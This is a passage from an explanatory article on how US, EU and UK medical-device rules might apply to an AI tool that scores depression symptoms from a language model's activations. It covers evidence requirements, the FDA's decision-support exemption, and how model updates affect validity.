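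The FDA had authorized more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices by November 2025, and according to its meeting summary, none of them used generative AI for a mental health condition. The FDA's background paper seems too broad in stating that none was for mental health, because Canvas Dx, an autism aid, uses machine learning, and the same paper lists autism aids among authorized mental health devices. After the FDA returned to the subject in August 2026, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

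### Evidence of accuracy and safe use

No published FDA standard specifies how accurate a depression readout has to be, but in 2024 the agency's advisers asked for several measures of a device's performance, including sensitivity and specificity where these apply, repeatability, reproducibility and measurement uncertainty. They wanted these for all the groups and settings in which people will use the device. A readout's repeatability will look perfect because its formula is fixed. Reproducibility is harder because two clinics may use different microphones, transcription software and opening questions.

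In 2025 the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed a hypothetical chatbot that treats depression, so its advice applies to a readout of a model's activations only by analogy. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), the committee wanted analyses to consider false negatives and study participants to resemble real patients. It also said it may be important to show that a device working alone does as well as one with human involvement.

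Counting false negatives makes a study of suicidality large. Suppose a company wants to show that its score detects 90% of patients with suicidal thoughts, with a margin of error of five percentage points. The number of such patients it needs is about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1}{0.05^2} \approx 140$$

If one patient in ten has suicidal thoughts, the company has to recruit and interview about 1,400 people. It would need many more to get an equally precise figure for older patients or for people speaking a second language.

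Gupta divides the risks of a diagnostic device into wrong information and information that people misinterpret or misuse. With the Symptom Vectors, new passages about mood had a median suicidality score of 0.85, which a busy clinician could easily misread as an 85% risk. An accuracy study wouldn't uncover this mistake, so the company would also have to watch clinicians use the display and ask them what they think the numbers mean.

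The FDA would also ask what the score adds to what a clinician already knows. A monitoring aid might add little for patients who fill in a PHQ-9 every week, and a lot for patients who have stopped, so the company would have to study the program in the kind of clinic where it expects to sell it.

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and took comments until 19 October. The paper isn't guidance and changes no policy. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, says formal policy could take months or years.

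The discussion paper proposes rating risk by how far software directs or takes action, and by what could happen if someone relies on a wrong output. A mood score that a psychiatrist reads before an appointment would be low risk on both counts. A suicidality score also only provides information, but a patient could die if someone relies on a falsely low one. Covington notes that the paper doesn't explain how these ratings relate to the three existing classes or how much evidence each level of risk would require. It's also unclear how a readout fits in, since it uses a generative model without having it generate anything.

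### Permission to wait

The FDA sometimes chooses not to enforce rules that legally apply to a device, a practice called enforcement discretion. It does this for some low-risk software, such as an app that offers psychiatric patients a coping skill each day. Since 2026 it has also used enforcement discretion in a pilot called TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes).

TEMPO is tied to ACCESS, a Medicare payment model that rewards providers for improving the health of patients with chronic conditions, including depression and anxiety. The FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* explains that companies in the pilot can ask the agency not to enforce its rules on authorization before sale, investigational devices, and even informed consent and ethics review. In return, they collect data on how their devices perform. The FDA expects them to apply for authorization eventually.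 The allowance covers only care within ACCESS, so a company would need authorization before selling the same device for the same purpose to other clinics.

In August 2026 the FDA admitted two mental health companies, Limbic and SonderMind, to its pilot, bringing the number of participants to four, MedTech Dive reports. Limbic's service, Unpacked, uses an AI voice agent to deliver 20-minute sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone. Clinicians review the sessions, receive safety alerts and can take over. Limbic's chief executive said in Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* that the company submitted more than 100 pages of documents, including nine peer-reviewed studies. SonderMind's app is for use alongside therapy or medication, but not by people with suicidality, mania, psychosis or post-traumatic stress disorder.

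Both products deliver treatment, so we can't infer much from their admission about whether the FDA would accept a symptom score. Admission also doesn't mean the FDA found that either product works, because it asks applicants only for a reasonable expectation of benefit, a much lower standard than it applies when it authorizes a device.

A monitoring aid might qualify for TEMPO if its maker could argue that closer tracking improves outcomes. The suicidality score would be an obstacle, because the FDA excludes devices with the potential for serious risk to patients. The maker might do better to enter with only the mood and somatic scores, but that would take new work. The three Symptom Vector scores depend on each other, so the maker couldn't simply hide the suicidality score.

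### The exemption for decision support

The company might avoid device regulation altogether. In 2016 Congress removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device. The current guidance, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced a version issued earlier that month. Software has to meet four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or signals and patterns from measuring equipment.
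2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

A readout that analyzes a patient's voice fails the first condition. The FDA's examples of devices include software that diagnoses bronchitis from the sound of people coughing or reciting sentences. Typed messages and a therapist's notes seem to be ordinary medical information. The status of a transcript is less clear, because the product as a whole starts from a recording even if the scoring step receives only text.

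The diagnostic test would probably not meet the third condition, since the FDA doesn't count a specific diagnostic output as support. However, the agency exercises enforcement discretion for software that meets the other conditions and gives a single recommendation because only one is clinically appropriate. A score above a cut-off for depression wouldn't obviously qualify, because a clinician has to rule out many other explanations.

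A monitoring aid has a better chance of qualifying if it offers options. For example, when the somatic score rises, it could suggest repeating the PHQ-9, asking about sleep or reviewing the patient's medicines. The company would also have to sell it only to professionals, because software that advises patients doesn't qualify.

A company's suicide alert could need authorization even if its sleep suggestions are exempt from device rules. Under the guidance, a program that estimates someone's future risk of heart disease can be exempt, but one that predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours can't. Software that detects a life-threatening condition and raises an alarm is also a device. The FDA reasons that clinicians under time pressure can't review the basis for a recommendation and are more likely to follow it blindly.

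### Can a clinician review a coefficient from layer 21?

The fourth condition bears directly on Zhu and colleagues' argument because it makes a tool's legal status depend partly on whether its reasoning can be seen. If a readout met all four conditions, the company could sell it without FDA review.

The company's lawyers would have a reasonable case. The guidance allows AI methods and doesn't require clinicians to follow the calculations. It recommends a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies, along with relevant facts about the patient and a warning if any inputs are missing. The company could publish the 51 excerpts that define the vectors, and the program could display the sentences that raised a score most, so that a psychiatrist who read "I wake at three every night" could decide for herself whether it described insomnia.

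Two of the FDA's examples of software that fails the condition support this argument. One suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites. It fails because its maker doesn't adequately disclose the inputs, the make-up of the datasets or the variables that most influenced a recommendation. The other ranks treatments for depression using a database of clinical studies. It fails because it doesn't provide the full study reports or identify the studies that best match the patient. Disclosure could fix both problems, so complexity alone doesn't seem to disqualify a product.

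The first argument against the readout is that clinicians can't interpret its numbers independently. The FDA wants recommendations to rest on information that the professional can be expected to understand independently. A psychiatrist knows what a 4 for sleep means on the MADRS, but to know what a somatic coefficient of 0.74 at layer 21 means, she has to trust the people who named it. She would also have to know that the mood score can fall because the suicidality score has risen.

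The highlighted sentences only partly solve this problem. They let the clinician check the patient's words, but the score may not have come from those sentences. If she reads the transcript and reaches her own conclusion, she has assessed the patient without reviewing the basis for the recommendation. The experiments with clinicians also showed that a list of reasons may not protect her from bad advice.

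The case against exemption is stronger for the Symptom Vectors as they stand. They have no clinical validation results to describe, so they would fall short of the guidance even if everyone accepted the coefficients. A future readout might qualify by showing the patient's words next to results from similar patients, but the coefficient would then add very little to the explanation. A model's written answer that quoted the same sentences and had equally good test results would be just as easy to review, so the exemption gives readouts no clear advantage over written answers.

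Qualifying for an exemption wouldn't show that a readout is accurate, either. Companies largely judge for themselves whether their software is exempt, and the FDA doesn't review an exempt product's validation study before the product goes on sale. A clinician would have to read the study and judge its quality.

### When the model changes

A Symptom Vector belongs to the exact set of weights that produced it. Suppose an update rotates every activation, so that $h$ becomes $Rh$, and adjusts the rest of the model to compensate. The model's written answers stay the same, but the old vector $v$ now gives

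$$v \cdot Rh \quad \text{instead of} \quad v \cdot h$$

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, $v$ is (1, 0), and a passage's activation is (2, 1). The projection onto $v$ is 2. After a quarter turn, the activation is (−1, 2) and its projection onto $v$ is −1, although projecting onto the rotated vector, (0, 1), would still give 2. A company that tested only the model's written answers would find nothing wrong, even though every projection onto the original $v$ was meaningless.

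Real updates are rarely this neat. A new model might have a different number of values per token, but then the old formula couldn't run and somebody would notice. Small changes are more dangerous because the program keeps returning plausible scores. The Symptom Vectors are especially fragile because their scores are sensitive to small shifts in the activations. Even compressing the same model to run on cheaper hardware could change the scores noticeably.

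Using an open model solves part of this problem. The company can download Gemma-3 and use the same weights for as long as the product is on sale. The readout would then be more stable than one built on a commercial chat service, whose owner can replace the model at any time. But to benefit from a better model, the company would have to build and validate new vectors.

A company that wants to read a closed model's activations usually has no access to them and can't control when the model changes. It would need an agreement with the model's owner to supply the activations and give warning of changes. In its discussion paper, the FDA asks how device makers should detect and respond to updates of other companies' models, such as through contracts or technical controls. It also suggests that model developers could voluntarily file information with the agency for device makers to cite. Applied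 Clinical Trials (2026) notes that such a file wouldn't authorize the model for any medical use, so the device maker would still have to prove that its own product works.

Outside researchers would need access too. At the 2025 meeting, Leo Anthony Celi and Almog Hilel of MIT urged the FDA to require interfaces that let independent researchers test AI mental health tools. Testing a readout would require an interface that returns more than written text.

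American law lets the FDA approve some updates in advance. A company can submit a predetermined change control plan with its device, and if the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can make the listed changes without a new application. The plan must describe the changes, give a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* adds that each new version needs its own device identifier, and that the label should summarize what changed and the evidence for it.

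A plan for a readout could cover rebuilding the vectors after a minor update to the same model. The company would keep a locked set of transcripts from patients whom clinicians had rated on the MADRS, and would use none of them to build the old or new vectors. It would run the original excerpts through the updated model, compute new vectors from them, and use those vectors to score the locked transcripts. It would release the update only if accuracy for each symptom and each main patient group stayed within limits set in advance.

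Correlation between old and new scores would be a poor test by itself. Suppose the company has converted its readout to MADRS points and the new version scores every patient 4 points lower. The old and new scores correlate perfectly and rank patients identically, so the AUC doesn't change. But every patient appears to improve by 4 points on the day of the update, and a psychiatrist might leave a dose unchanged because of it. The protocol should limit the average shift as well as the size of individual changes.

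For patients already being followed, the safest approach is to rescore their earlier transcripts with the new version. That requires the clinic to keep recordings or transcripts of therapy, which some patients will reasonably refuse. Alternatively, the clinic can run both versions on the same few appointments and mark the change on the patient's chart.

Replacing Gemma-3 with a different model is probably too large a change for such a plan. The company would have to choose a new layer, build new vectors and perhaps set new cut-offs, and it couldn't predict how the new model would fail. The FDA has asked how specific a plan for generative AI can be but has not settled the question. Until it does, a company would be wise to treat a new model as a new device.

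### Europe and Britain

The EU's Medical Device Regulation also defines a device by its intended purpose, and the definition explicitly includes monitoring and prediction alongside diagnosis. It has no equivalent of the American exemption for reviewable decision support. Under Rule 11, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously worsen someone's health, and class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm.

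The research tool would again fall outside the rules if nobody used it in care. The monitoring aid and the diagnostic test would both be at least class IIa. If a product gave a suicidality score, the company would have to explain why a missed warning couldn't contribute to a death, and the product might end up in class III. In all these classes, an independent organization called a notified body must assess the product before sale.

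The EU's AI Act also classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs assessment by a notified body, whether or not the separate rules on emotion recognition apply. Makers of high-risk systems must give users clear instructions that include the system's accuracy and known limits, and must design the system so that users can interpret its output properly. The people overseeing it must be able to override it and to recognize automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output. These rules don't require anyone to see activations, so a well-tested written answer with good instructions could comply. An activation readout might not comply if clinicians misunderstood it.

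These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. The Act as adopted in 2024 set August 2027 as their start date, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028 at the latest. A month later it also proposed removing medical devices from the group of products to which the duties apply directly. The device regulation is already in force, so a company selling a readout in December 2026 would need a notified body's certificate whether or not these proposals are adopted.

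In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) considers a mental health product's purpose and what its software does. British rules still derive from older EU law, which lets manufacturers certify much of their software themselves as Class I, while Class IIa requires an independent check. Fierce Healthcare reports that Limbic was the first mental health AI product to receive Class IIa certification in the UK. A certificate applies only to a particular product and its stated purpose, so a company selling a symptom readout would need its own evidence.
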